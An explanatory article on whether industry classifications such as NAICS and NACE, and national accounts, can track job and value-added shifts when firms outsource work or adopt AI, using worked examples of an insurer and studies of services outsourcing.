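# Can standard industry classifications track restructuring caused by AI adoption?

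## How is a job assigned to an industry?

An industry classification is a numbered list of economic activities. Statistical agencies use it to sort workplaces and businesses, then publish figures for each industry, such as how many people work in manufacturing, how quickly health care is growing and how much of national income comes from finance. The United States, Canada and Mexico share a list called the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which dates from 1997. The European Union uses NACE, a more detailed version of the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC).

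Governments and economists now use industry statistics to look for the effects of artificial intelligence on jobs and output. These statistics assign an industry code to each workplace or firm, not to each worker, so everyone on the payroll is counted in the employer's industry regardless of what they do. As a result, the statistics can show a job moving to another industry when the work is the same, and they can fail to show a complete change in the work if the employer's code stays the same.

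### One clerk, from the payroll to the published table

The job of a customer-service clerk in the main office of an American car insurer is assigned to an industry using information from the insurer. Every quarter, the insurer files an unemployment insurance report with its state, giving the number of employees in each month and the total wages. Employers with several sites usually break these figures down by site. A state agency gives each site an industry code based on the employer's description of the business, and the clerk's job is counted under the code for the main office. The clerk is not consulted, and in most states the report does not include the clerk's job title.

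The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles these state records into a quarterly census of nearly all payroll jobs and uses NAICS to classify each establishment, which is a single physical workplace. The census counts the clerk as an employee of an establishment with the code 524126, for insurers that sell property and casualty cover directly.

The monthly jobs figures in the news come from a separate survey, which asks a sample of employers how many people they have on the payroll. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Classification Overview*, the bureau draws this sample from the quarterly census's list of employers and resets the survey's estimates to the census count once a year. A wrong code in the tax record therefore tends to end up in both the census and the survey. The monthly release counts the clerk under "financial activities", which combines finance and insurance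 with real estate.

The Census Bureau, which runs a full count of businesses every five years, uses its own list. The codes on that list come from tax and social security records, supplemented by codes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to the Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology*. The online questionnaire for the 2022 count also used machine learning to help assign the code, according to the bureau's *What's New for the 2022 Economic Census*. Because there are two lists that draw on several sources, the same building can have two different codes.

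### What a NAICS code contains

A NAICS code has up to six digits, and each extra digit narrows the category. The counts below come from *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024), a notice from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets US statistical standards. The last column shows where the clerk's workplace falls.

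| Level | Digits | Categories (US, 2022 version) | The clerk's workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 2 | 20 | 52 Finance and insurance |
| Subsector | 3 | 96 | 524 Insurance carriers and related activities |
| Industry group | 4 | 308 | 5241 Insurance carriers |
| NAICS industry | 5 | 689 | 52412 Direct insurance, except life, health and medical |
| National industry | 6 | 1,012 | 524126 Direct property and casualty insurance |

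Figures for the three countries are mostly comparable down to the fifth digit. Each country can use the sixth as it likes.

The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) groups establishments solely by the similarity of their production processes. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) lists the criteria for similarity as the mix of inputs, the skills of the workers and the process itself. The type of customer is not a criterion. Under the older US system, the Standard Industrial Classification, an office furniture dealer could count as a wholesaler because it sold to businesses. Under NAICS, the ​classification depends on how the dealer operates, so a showroom open to the public can count as retail.

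Most workplaces do more than one thing, but each gets a single industry code based on its primary activity. In the United States, this is usually the activity that brings in the most revenue. The code applies to everyone who works there, so an insurer's lawyers, programmers, clerks and canteen cooks all appear in industry tables as insurance workers.

If the insurer moves its clerks to a separate building where they only take calls for the rest of the company, that building is an auxiliary unit, an establishment that serves other establishments of the same firm. The old American system gave auxiliary units the industry of the parent company. NAICS classifies them by the service they provide, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains. A call centre falls in sector 56, administrative and support services, so the clerks' jobs leave the finance sector even though their employer and pay stay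 the same.

### Output, intermediate inputs and value added

European practice picks the main activity by value added, and so does ISIC. The same measure underlies the output side of every industry table.

Value added is the value of what a producer makes, called its output, minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it buys from other producers and uses up in production. Suppose a contractor charges the insurer $10 million a year to answer its calls and spends $3 million on rent, electricity and phone lines. The contractor's value added is $7 million, which covers its staff's pay and any surplus. Suppose the insurer's output is $50 million. An insurer's output is the charge for its service, which is much smaller than the premiums it collects. The insurer buys the call service for $10 million and other inputs for $12 million, so its value added is $28 million.

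The two firms' outputs add up to $60 million, but that total counts the call service twice, once in the contractor's sales and again in the insurer's price. Their value added totals $35 million, which counts the service only once. This is why gross domestic product is a sum of value added, with an adjustment for taxes on products.

*NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025), a manual from the EU's statistical office, values output at the price the producer receives before taxes on the product, and inputs at the price the buyer pays.

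### How ISIC and NACE differ

NACE and ISIC are identical at the top two levels. Below that, NACE splits many ISIC categories further to suit European economies. Its sections are coded with letters and its most detailed classes with four digits. Its grouping principle is looser than that of NAICS. The production process matters most at the lowest level, while at higher levels Eurostat gives more weight to what a business makes and how customers use it.

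The bigger difference lies in the unit that gets the code. The UN Statistics Division (2025) sets out the choices in a simple grid:

| | Not split by location | Split by location |
|---|---|---|
| **Not split by activity** | Enterprise | Local unit |
| **Split by activity** | Kind-of-activity unit | Establishment |

An enterprise, or firm, is a business under common ownership or control, and it may have sites in several industries. The UN's statisticians regard establishments and kind-of-activity units as the best fit for ISIC, though they acknowledge that the choice often depends on the available data. Much of the European data is at the firm level. The EU's annual business tables follow the definition of business statistics in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/137* (2023) and its companion rules, and the main tables report on "activities of enterprises".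 In these tables, a European insurer's clerks count as insurance workers whichever site they work at.

Workers who answer an insurer's calls stop counting as insurance workers when the insurer hands the calls to a contractor. Under Eurostat's rules, the insurer stays in insurance, as though it still did everything itself. The contractor is classified by the part of the service it performs, here group 82.2, customer support via call centres.

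Eurostat's "top-down" method classifies a business with several activities by finding the section with the largest share of value added, then the largest division within that section, then the largest group, and then the largest class. Its manual gives the example of a business with eight activities, the largest of which is the wholesale of farm machinery, at 28% of value added. The five manufacturing activities add up to 52%, against 35% for all trade and 13% for engineering advice, so the business belongs in manufacturing. Within manufacturing, machinery accounts for 42% and metal products for 10%, so the division is machinery. Two more steps lead to machinery for food processing, at 23%. The business gets that code, so industry statistics count its wholesale staff under the manufacture of food machinery.

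Few firms keep accounts that show value added by activity, so statisticians use turnover, wages or headcount instead, which can mislead. Turnover, for example, overstates the size of trading activities, which bring in a lot of money for little value added. Under Eurostat's stability rule, statisticians look at the mix over the previous two or three years when a business's activities are almost evenly balanced. They change a unit's code for survey purposes at most once a year.

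### One firm, coded twice

The industry assigned to a job can depend heavily on the unit being classified. For example, a hypothetical firm employs 1,000 people at three sites: a pump factory, a research laboratory that also takes outside clients, and a head office. The factory produces most of the value added.

| Site | Jobs | Coded by establishment (NAICS) | Coded by enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
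| Factory | 600 | Manufacturing | Manufacturing |
| Laboratory | 250 | Professional, scientific and technical services | Manufacturing |
| Head office | 150 | Management of companies and enterprises | Manufacturing |

Classifying by establishment gives manufacturing 600 jobs, while classifying by firm gives it 1,000, and both figures are valid. Statistics Canada warns that establishment and firm data show different industrial distributions and are not directly comparable. It recommends using the broader levels of NAICS to classify whole firms, because a complex firm is more likely to fit inside one sector than inside one detailed industry. The United States used to have a separate standard for classifying firms, but the Office of Management and Budget's *North American Industry Classification System* (2021) abolished it and kept only the establishment standard.

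The two methods also give different results when a firm cuts jobs. If the factory cuts 400 jobs and the laboratory becomes the largest source of value added, classifying by establishment shows manufacturing losing 400 jobs. Under classification by enterprise, the whole firm moves to research once the new balance has lasted long enough to satisfy the stability rule, so manufacturing loses 1,000 jobs and research gains 600. The net loss is still 400, but a reader who saw only the manufacturing figure would think it was two and a half times as large.

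Eurostat treats bookkeeping, storage and similar support work as ancillary, so it is classified with the activity it supports. Research is not ancillary, because it is not used up in current production. Under Eurostat's rules, statisticians should treat a research laboratory as its own unit where separate figures for it exist.

### Industry, occupation, product and task

A clerk's job is classified by workplace in industry statistics and by the work itself in occupational statistics. In the US occupational system, clerks who handle customers' questions and complaints are customer service representatives (code 43-4051), whether they work for an insurer, a call-centre contractor or a hospital. If the insurer contracts out its calls and a clerk moves to the contractor, an occupation table shows no change, but an industry table shows one job fewer in finance and one more in administrative and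 support services.

A product is what a business sells, and the same product can come from several industries. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of flu shots, which doctors' offices, hospitals and walk-in clinics all provide, though they belong to three different NAICS industries. Counting all flu shots means adding up products across industries, and North America has a separate product classification for this. The clerk's calls can also come from more than one industry, because an insurer produces them for itself and a contractor sells them.

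A task is one piece of a job, such as correcting an address or taking down the details of an accident. An occupation includes many tasks, but industry tables do not list tasks.

The technology used to do the work generally does not determine a company's industry either. Eurostat writes that technology "is not a general criterion" for defining an activity in NACE. A company that lends money through an app is classified under financial services, along with high-street banks. A company that sells software to those banks is classified under computing and information services.

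### Why the codes change so slowly

The United States considers changes to NAICS in years ending in 2 or 7. The Office of Management and Budget planned for a decision on the next version during 2026 and its release in January 2027. Canada and Mexico follow the same cycle.

Agencies could revise classifications more often, but this would make figures harder to compare over time. Eurostat notes that long gaps between revisions make a classification less relevant, while short ones damage these comparisons. Revisions are also expensive, because agencies have to recode their registers and rewrite their questionnaires, and firms have to find their category in the new list.

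An industry also needs enough establishments for agencies to publish figures without revealing any one firm's data. If only two firms in a state belong to an industry, each can subtract its own numbers from the state total to get the other's. This requirement is especially hard for new industries to meet because they start small. For the 2022 revision, several commenters wanted separate codes for makers of renewable chemicals and products from biological materials. The Office of Management and Budget created one for compost and rejected the rest because it judged that the industries were too small to publish and that splitting existing ones would damage the time series. It added product codes instead, so that agencies could measure the field before deciding whether to create an industry for it. Statistics Canada has also postponed a review of its data centre category until after the 2027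 revision.

Elsewhere the intervals between revisions have been longer. The UN Statistics Division's *Update on ISIC, Rev. 5* (2023) dates the original ISIC to 1948 and shows irregular revisions since, with a gap of about two decades after 1968. The UN Statistics Division (2022) had argued for a regular cycle, partly so that countries could plan the changeover in their registers, surveys and national accounts. NACE went from 2008 to 2025 without a revision.

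Statistical agencies also take years to adopt a new code list across all their data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics moved its monthly payroll figures to the 2022 version of NAICS in February 2023, but the Census Bureau expects to finish moving most of its business surveys only by the end of 2027, when the next version will already be out. In Europe, the new NACE applies to most business data from 2025, and member states had to code some of that year's annual figures under both the old list and the new one. A European Commission regulation moves the national accounts to the new list in September 2029. Until then, a European job count and a value-added figure for what looks like the same industry may use different definitions of it.

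## What do the statistics record when AI takes over a task?

Industry tables show employment and value added for establishments with a given code, but they don't list work done by AI separately. When software starts answering an insurer's calls, the entries depend on who employed the clerks, who sold the software and how the insurer paid for it.

A second invented insurer, larger than the one above, has sales of $100 million a year, where sales are measured as statisticians do, by the charge for its service. It spends $40 million on inputs, which leaves value added of $60 million. Of that, $50 million goes to its 1,000 staff and $10 million is surplus. A hundred of the staff are clerks who answer customers' calls, and they cost $5 million.

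### Five decisions about the same calls

The insurer can replace the clerks with an AI service that costs $2 million a year, or move them to a call-centre contractor that charges $4 million. The contractor may later replace the clerks with AI, or the insurer may end the contract and answer the calls in-house with AI and ten new staff. The insurer can also keep the clerks and have existing staff build software worth $2 million.

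To simplify the arithmetic, the example assumes that the AI service costs $2 million whoever buys it and that the AI company takes on no extra staff. The AI company buys no inputs for this work, and the contractor buys none except the AI service. Policyholders pay $100 million throughout. The table shows the position after each decision, with value added in millions of dollars. The third and fourth decisions start from the outsourced position, and the others start from the original one.

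| | Finance jobs | Business support jobs | Finance value added | Business support value added | Software value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurer buys AI | 900 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Insurer outsources | 900 | 100 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| Contractor automates | 900 | 0 | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| Insurer ends contract, uses AI and 10 staff | 910 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
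| Insurer's staff build software | 1,000 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

**Buying AI.** The job figures are right in this case, because 100 people in finance lose their jobs and finance shows 100 fewer jobs. The insurer's inputs rise to $42 million, so its value added falls to $58 million, and the software industry gains the other $2 million. Total value added is still $60 million, which hides a large change in who receives it. Of the $5 million that the clerks were paid, $2 million now goes to the AI company and $3 million to the insurer's surplus. That change shows up only in the split between pay and surplus, where pay drops from 83% of the insurer's value added to 78%. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) argues for watching this labour share closely, because automation can move income from workers to the owners of the technology.

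**Outsourcing.** Finance again shows 100 fewer jobs, and its value added falls by $4 million, twice as much as when the insurer bought AI. These losses are not real, because the same people are still answering the same calls. The apparent productivity growth is not real either. Value added per worker in finance rises from $60,000 to about $62,200 only because the work that left added less value per head than the work that stayed. The labour share also falls, to 80%, although no machine has replaced anyone. The clerks do take a pay cut, since a contractor that takes in $4 million cannot spend $5 million on their wages, but job counts do not record it.

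When the contractor then automates the work, 100 jobs and $2 million of value added disappear from business support, while finance does not change. Anyone looking for signs of AI in the finance figures would miss the event, and the call centre figures would show a loss with no sign that it came from insurance work. How badly the tables misplace the loss depends on the years compared. A comparison of the original position with the final one would show finance down 100 jobs and business support back where it started, just as if the insurer had bought the AI itself.

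Ending the contract is the most misleading decision for anyone who reads only the finance figures. The insurer hires ten people for $500,000 and its value added rises from $56 million to $58 million, so finance appears to be growing. But the contractor's 100 clerks lose their jobs, so the two sectors together lose 90 jobs while the finance figures show a gain of ten.

**Building software.** National accounts treat software that a firm makes for its own use as an investment, as though the insurer had produced a $2 million asset and sold it to itself. This raises its output to $102 million and its value added to $62 million, with no change in jobs. If the software replaces the clerks a year later and the insurer builds no more software, finance loses 100 jobs and the insurer's value added drops back to $60 million. The industry would appear to have shrunk, although the insurer's sales were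 the same in both years. Because the insurer built the software itself, the statistics record no purchase of AI to explain the lost jobs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that policyholders go on paying $100 million. If competition forces the insurer that bought AI to pass its whole $3 million saving on to them, sales fall to $97 million, the insurer's value added falls to $55 million, and the combined value added of the insurer and the AI company is $57 million. In principle, a price index corrects for this by treating the same service at a lower price as a price cut, which leaves real output unchanged. That works only if statisticians can tell that the service is the same, which is hard when a chatbot has replaced a conversation with a person. Coyle and Poquiz expect cases in which AI removes customer support and administrative work that used to count towards GDP, so that measured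 output falls while customers are no worse off.

If the AI company is abroad, the $2 million is an import. Finance still shows $58 million, but the domestic software industry doesn't gain the other $2 million, so the country's GDP is $2 million lower than before.

### Three worked examples from the US accounts

The insurer's figures follow the ordinary rules of national accounting, but those rules leave some choices about software to the statistical agency. In the United States that is the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), by three BEA economists, works through three small transactions to show where AI appears in supply and use tables. These tables record the industries that make each product and the industries and final buyers that use it.

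In the first example, a telecommunications company pays a computer systems design company $100 for a new AI customer-service application. The design company spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so it adds $80 of value: $50 in pay and $30 in surplus. Its suppliers add the other $20. The telecommunications company's purchase counts as investment in software, so GDP rises by $100.

In the second example, the same company develops the application itself with its existing staff and equipment. BEA counts $50 of research and development and $50 of software as investment, and GDP again rises by $100. This time the full $100 is value added in telecommunications and appears as surplus, because that is how BEA records an asset that a business creates for its own use.

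In the third example, a computer systems design company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, then writes custom software and sells it for $100. The licence is an intermediate input. The AI provider adds $25 of value and the design company adds $75.

| Example | Who adds the value | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI software bought from a design company | Design company $80, its suppliers $20 | $100 |
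| AI software built in-house | Telecommunications company $100 | $100 |
| Code generator licensed to write software for sale | AI provider $25, design company $75 | $100 |

Total value added is the same whether a company buys software or builds it, but the choice changes which industry it is recorded in. A customer-service application adds $100 to value added in telecommunications if a telecommunications company builds it, and nothing if the company buys it. So if telecommunications companies stopped buying such applications and started writing their own, computer systems design would appear to shrink and telecommunications to grow, even if the software in use were identical.

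The length of the licence also matters, because BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its handbook on the national accounts, counts software used in production as investment if it has a service life of at least a year. If the code generator's licence had run for two years, the $25 would have been investment too. The design company's value added would then be $100, the AI provider's would still be $25, and GDP would rise by $125 in the year of the sale. The insurer lays off 100 clerks whichever licence it buys. If it pays $2 million for a short subscription, finance's value added is $58 million and the total is $60 million. If it pays $2 million for software that will last three years, finance's value added is $60 million and the total is $62 million.

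Highfill and colleagues warn against reading the $25 in their third example as the value of AI in the finished software. If the code generator makes the design company's programmers faster, that gain should end up in the company's surplus, where no one can separate it from the rest. They also left out AI's effects on employment and productivity as outside the scope of the exercise. The example of the insurer's five decisions does include jobs, but it holds everything else constant.

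### What the tables miss

The supply and use tables record the $2 million that the insurer pays for AI under software or computer services, alongside payroll programs and website hosting. The tables have thousands of product categories and distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for cutting wood. But *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) confirmed in April 2026 that they had no category for AI alone.

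Agencies also have trouble observing the purchase from the buyer's side. BEA estimates software purchases from the revenue that software companies report, then allocates them to buyers. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. Adoption surveys generally ask whether a firm uses AI, but not what kind it buys or how much it spends. The accounts should show the insurer's value added falling from $60 million to $58 million, but if statisticians cannot tell that an insurer was the buyer, they may attribute part of the $2 million to other industries.

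Some uses of AI involve no separate payment. Coyle and Poquiz give the examples of AI features built into search engines and office software, and free versions of chatbots. An insurer whose office software gains an AI assistant at no extra charge would report the same inputs as before, even if the assistant does a tenth of the clerks' work.

They also make a more basic objection, which better data on purchases would not remove. AI changes how firms produce things as well as what they buy and sell. Had input-output tables existed when steam engines arrived, they would have shown industry buying more engines and producing more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. Seeing that would have required counting factories and the textile workers who had moved to towns. Likewise, if an insurer bought the same accountancy and legal services as before from firms that now use AI to produce them,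 the tables would look much the same until prices or quantities changed. This objection seems right, but it is a reason to add other data, not to ignore the tables, which do show that the insurer has begun to pay a contractor.

### Valuing software that nobody sells

How the statistics record the fifth decision, to build software in-house, depends most on how an agency makes its estimates. Because the software isn't sold, it has no price, and BEA values it at what it cost to make. According to its 2019 handbook, BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wages and halves the result, assuming they spend about half their time on new or improved software for their employer. It then adds other staff costs, purchased inputs and a charge for the equipment used.

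BEA makes this estimate for whole industries, but the effect is easier to see in one firm. If the insurer has 20 programmers earning $100,000 each, $1 million of their $2 million in wages goes into the estimate, whether they write one program that year or use a code generator to write ten. If the insurer then finds that ten programmers are enough, the estimate falls to $500,000, even if they produce as much software as the 20 did. And if the insurer's claims staff build a tool themselves by describing it to an AI model, their time does not count, because they are neither programmers nor systems analysts. The statistics would then show value added of $60 million in finance, instead of the $62 million the rule calls for.

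BEA has less data for its quarterly estimates of in-house software than for its annual ones. Until the annual data arrive, it extends the estimate using employment in four industries: computer systems design, software publishing, data processing and hosting, and computer equipment manufacturing. This is reasonable if programmer employment rises and falls together across industries. But if software companies laid off programmers because of AI while insurers started writing more of their own software, the quarterly estimate of in-house software would fall as the actual amount rose.

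BEA's proposed method for valuing data has the same weakness. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules asks countries to treat data that firms collect for their own use as an investment, with a target date of 2029–2030. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes BEA's proposed method. For each occupation, BEA multiplies the number of employees by their pay and by the share of their time spent creating data, then scales up for other costs. The time shares come largely from the skills that employers list in job advertisements. BEA sets any share below 10% to zero and uses the same share for each occupation every year. If AI halves the time an occupation spends creating data, the estimate will not reflect this until BEA revises the share.

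### Splitting a change into "within" and "between"

The five decisions affect one insurer, but published figures for a whole economy give only the combined totals of many such decisions. Economists often try to separate the effects with a decomposition, which splits the change in an occupation's share of all jobs into two parts. One part comes from industries using more or less of the occupation. The other comes from the growth or decline of industries that use it heavily.

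Write S for the occupation's share of all employment. For each industry i, let wᵢ be the industry's share of all employment and sᵢ the occupation's share of the jobs in that industry. Then

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

and the change in S between two dates is

change in S = Σ (mean wᵢ × change in sᵢ) + Σ (mean sᵢ × change in wᵢ)

where each mean is the average of the figures at the two dates. The first sum is the within component and the second is the between component.

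In a hypothetical economy with only two industries, finance and business support each have 1,000 staff. Finance has 100 clerks and business support has 800. Finance then moves all its clerks to business support, as in the outsourcing decision.

| | w before | w after | s before | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 50% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Business support | 50% | 55% | 80% | 81.8% |

The within component is 0.475 × (−0.10) + 0.525 × 0.018, or about −3.8 percentage points. The between component is 0.05 × (−0.05) + 0.809 × 0.05, or about +3.8 points. They cancel out because 900 of the 2,000 workers were clerks both before and after the move.

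The total is correct, but its components are misleading. The only change was that a hundred people changed employer. Yet the negative within-industry component looks like industries needing fewer clerks, as they would after automation, and the positive between-industry component looks like rising demand for business support.

The table below applies the other decisions to the same two-industry economy. "Insurer" stands for the whole of finance, and the ten new staff in the last row count as clerks. The third and fourth rows assume the clerks have already moved. The table excludes the AI company's staff.

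| | Within (points) | Between (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks move to the contractor | −3.8 | +3.8 | 0 |
| Insurer replaces its own 100 clerks with AI | −4.9 | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Contractor replaces 100 clerks with AI | −1.0 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Insurer ends contract, uses AI and 10 staff | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.6 |

In the second and third rows, AI replaces 100 clerks and clerks' share of all jobs falls by 2.9 points. The within-industry component of that fall is 4.9 points when the insurer replaces them, which is more than the whole fall. It is 1.0 point when the contractor does, because about two-thirds of the fall is then between industries. An economist who used the within-industry component to measure automation would therefore estimate different effects for the same number of jobs lost to the same technology.

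Some of this depends on the choice of weights. If each industry's starting figures are used instead of averages, the outsourcing example gives −4.1 points within industries and +3.5 between them. The remaining 0.6 points belong to neither component, because finance lost its clerks and shrank at the same time. Using averages splits this remainder equally between the two components. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, reports the remainder as a third term in its main results and the two-part version in an appendix. It applies the method to AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist, to examine whether employers are advertising different jobs or describing the same jobs differently. Keeping the third term is more transparent, but in the outsourcing example the two large components still have opposite signs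 and describe a change that did not take place.

Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993), in *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, analysed employment in 450 industries. Between 1979 and 1989, American manufacturers shed 2.2 million production workers, a fall of 15%, while the number of other staff grew by 3%. Most of the shift towards other staff took place within industries, and the economists concluded that labour-saving technology was the most likely cause. The within component alone could not have established this, because a factory that contracts out some of its production work also ends up with a smaller share of production workers. But the shift was also larger in industries that invested more in computers and in research and development, a pattern that contracting out would not obviously produce. Studies of AI need the same kind of second test,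 with data on which industries bought or built it.

Outsourcing distorts the total in the last column less, because a clerk who moves to a contractor keeps the same occupation. *Structural Transformation of Occupation Employment* (Duernecker and Herrendorf, 2022) uses this property to test whether outsourcing was a major cause of the long shift of jobs from goods production (including farming, mining and manufacturing) to services.

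The occupation total can still be misleading for two reasons, the first of which is the data. The main American source for jobs by occupation and industry is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an annual survey better suited to describing a single year than to comparing years. Santiago Calderón lists changes over the years in its occupation codes, industry codes, sample design, estimation methods, data collection, scope and reference period. BEA merges occupations into broader groups that stay consistent, which loses detail. A fall of two or three points in an occupation's share, like those in the table, could come partly from such a change, so it is worth checking the survey's history before attributing the fall to AI.

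The other is that a job title can stay the same when the work changes. Coyle and Poquiz describe a newsroom in which AI drafts the routine articles and a smaller team of editors checks and refines them. The statistics record fewer journalists but not how the work of those who remain has changed. Similarly, the insurer's ten new staff might spend the day reading what the AI told customers and stepping in when it was wrong, but the survey would still count them as customer service representatives.

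## How much of the shift from manufacturing to services was outsourcing?

Manufacturers have outsourced work for decades, and economists have estimated in several ways how many jobs moved with it. Their results are the best available guide to how much purchased services can distort industry figures. In the United States, services employed 60% of workers in 1947 and more than 83% by the early 2010s, according to Berlingieri, an economist at the London School of Economics. If much of that rise came from firms buying services that their own staff used to provide, part of manufacturing's decline was the same work being counted in a different industry.

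About 40% of manufacturing employment is in service functions, such as running the IT help desk, according to the OECD paper *Offshoring of Services Functions and Labour Market Adjustments* (Nordås, 2019). If manufacturers bought all of these services from other firms, manufacturing employment would fall by about 40%, even with no loss of production jobs.

### Holding demand fixed

Berlingieri's method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It has five steps:

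1. For a starting year, work out how many cents of each input an industry buys per dollar of its own output.
2. Add the inputs of its suppliers, and of their suppliers, to get the total requirements for a dollar of each product.
3. Hold final demand fixed, so that households and other final buyers go on dividing their spending between products as they did in the starting year.
4. Swap in the later year's requirements and compute the share of workers each industry would need to meet the old demand.
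5. Compare the predicted change in employment shares with the actual one.

Suppose final buyers spend $60 on manufactured goods and $40 on services. Manufacturers buy 10 cents' worth of services per dollar of output, and service firms buy no inputs. Manufacturers then pay service firms $6, which leaves value added of $54 in manufacturing and $46 in services. The model has no capital, so all value added goes to workers. If everyone earns the same wage, jobs also split 54 to 46.

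Years later, manufacturers buy 25 cents' worth of services per dollar. Final buyers still spend $60 on goods and $40 on services, but value added is now $45 in manufacturing and $55 in services, and manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen by nine points. If the observed fall was 30 points, the change in input-output links accounts for 30% of it.

Using American tables for 1947 to 2002, Berlingieri found that these changes accounted for 36% of the rise in services' share of employment and 25% of the fall in manufacturing's. In Berlingieri's summary of the research for an LSE magazine in winter 2013–14, the figures are 33% and 22%. Both sets of figures come from the same tables, so a difference in period does not explain the gap.

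Both versions cover every change in what industries buy, including changes unrelated to outsourcing. Berlingieri made a narrower estimate by fixing only the demand for professional and business services (from accounting, law and engineering to security and cleaning) at its 1947 level. Services' share of employment would then have been 3 percentage points lower, which is 14% of its rise, and manufacturing's 2.9 points higher, which is 16% of its fall. The contribution was larger in the later part of the period, at 21% of both the rise and the fall. Imported business services made almost no difference (0.03 points).

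The narrower estimate excludes auxiliary units such as head offices. Input-output data don't show firm boundaries clearly, so a head office that does the accounts for its own factories can look like an outside supplier. Berlingieri found that auxiliary units' share of all employment barely changed over the period, so they can't explain the industry's growth.

As a second check, Berlingieri looked at occupations with at least 9% of their workers in professional and business services. These occupations made up 24.2% of all employment in 1950 and 28.2% in 2010, with almost no rise after 1970, when professional and business services grew fastest. Within them, the share of workers employed by manufacturers fell and the share employed by business service firms rose. Outsourcing would produce roughly this pattern, since it moves work to different employers without much changing the amount done.

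### Why buying more services may not be outsourcing

Professional and business services gained 9.2 percentage points of total employment, about 40% of the growth of the whole service sector. In *Outsourcing and Imported Services in BEA's Industry Accounts*, Yuskavage, Strassner and Medeiros saw the impact of outsourcing "clearly" in the growth of professional and business services from 8.7% of American GDP in 1987 to 11.6%. But outsourcing accounts for only 3 points of employment in Berlingieri's counterfactual. One reason is that when a bank or hospital outsources its accounts, jobs move from one service industry to another, so the total for services stays the same.

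Firms also buy services that their own employees never performed. A manufacturer that hires a security company to protect its computer network in 2002 is not outsourcing a job it had in 1947. Berlingieri raises a mixed case, in which a firm stops employing clerks and buys the work of computer specialists from another company. The purchase replaces the clerks, but the specialists do a different task, and the clerks' task no longer exists. The tables show the same change when an insurer replaces clerks with an AI service bought from another company.

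Prices can shift the links even when firms buy the same quantities. Suppose that in the earlier example the price of business services rises by half while manufacturers keep buying the same amount and charging the same for their goods. They now spend 15 cents per dollar of output on services, up from 10, and the model predicts a three-point fall in manufacturing's share of jobs even though no work has moved.

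### Two Canadian answers

Prices caused this problem in Canada, where manufacturing's share of employment fell from 19.1% in 1976 to 9.7% in 2014. *The Evolution of Manufacturing Employment in Canada* (Capeluck, 2015) applied Berlingieri's methods to the years 1976 to 2008. Changes in input-output links appeared to explain 76.3% of the fall over those years, three times the American figure. But much of that came from refineries, whose spending on crude oil rose with its price, and the model also predicted implausibly large growth in mining and oil extraction jobs.

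Capeluck estimated the effect of outsourcing by holding manufacturers' purchases of business and financial services at their 1976 level, and found that it explained only 3.5% of manufacturing's decline. In the employment data, workers in business service occupations who moved out of manufacturing accounted for between 13% and 29% of the decline, depending on which occupations Capeluck included. The second estimate is about four to eight times the first, for the same country.

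Calver and Capeluck (2016), in *Further Evidence on the Contribution of Services Outsourcing*, first rebuilt the input-output tables to remove the effect of price changes. This cut the share of manufacturing's decline explained by all changes in links between industries from 76.3% to 46.3%. The model still predicted poorly where people worked, with an average error of 1.88 percentage points per industry. Purchases of business and financial services explained about 3% of the decline, much as before. Using more detailed occupations from the census gave a range of 25% to 38%, so the gap remained.

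A flaw in how the employment method attributes jobs did explain the gap. In 1987, about 26% of Canadian manufacturing workers were in business service occupations. Suppose a manufacturing sector with 100 workers, 26 of them in such occupations, loses half its orders and cuts every occupation by half. If the 13 service workers who lose their jobs find similar work in other industries, the method attributes 26% of the sector's job losses to outsourcing, although no work was outsourced.

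Calver and Capeluck therefore counted only the part of the movement that exceeded what a uniform cut would have produced. This excess accounted for between 0% and 8.3% of manufacturing's decline, depending on how strictly they defined business service occupations.

The correction looks right in principle, but it may go too far. It assumes that a shrinking manufacturer cuts accountants as fast as machinists, but Berman, Bound and Griliches found that American manufacturers did not do so in the 1980s. If office jobs normally fall more slowly than production jobs, a fall at the same rate in both could be a sign that some office work has gone to contractors. The 8.3% is therefore better read as an estimate than as an upper limit.

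### Counting services with the goods they go into

Another approach is to regroup workers by the final product they help to make. An accountant at an outside firm who keeps a car maker's books then counts towards cars, and a steelworker whose steel goes into a hospital's equipment counts towards health care. Montresor and Vittucci Marzetti (2007), in *The deindustrialisation/tertiarisation hypothesis reconsidered*, did this for Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States combined, and called each regrouped total a "subsystem".

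The number of hours that industry i contributes to final product j is

nᵢⱼ = lᵢ × (Lᵢⱼ × yⱼ ÷ qᵢ)

where lᵢ is the total hours worked in industry i, qᵢ is its output, yⱼ is final spending on product j, and Lᵢⱼ is the output of industry i needed, directly and through other suppliers, for a dollar of final sales of j. The part in brackets is the fraction of industry i's output that ends up in product j.

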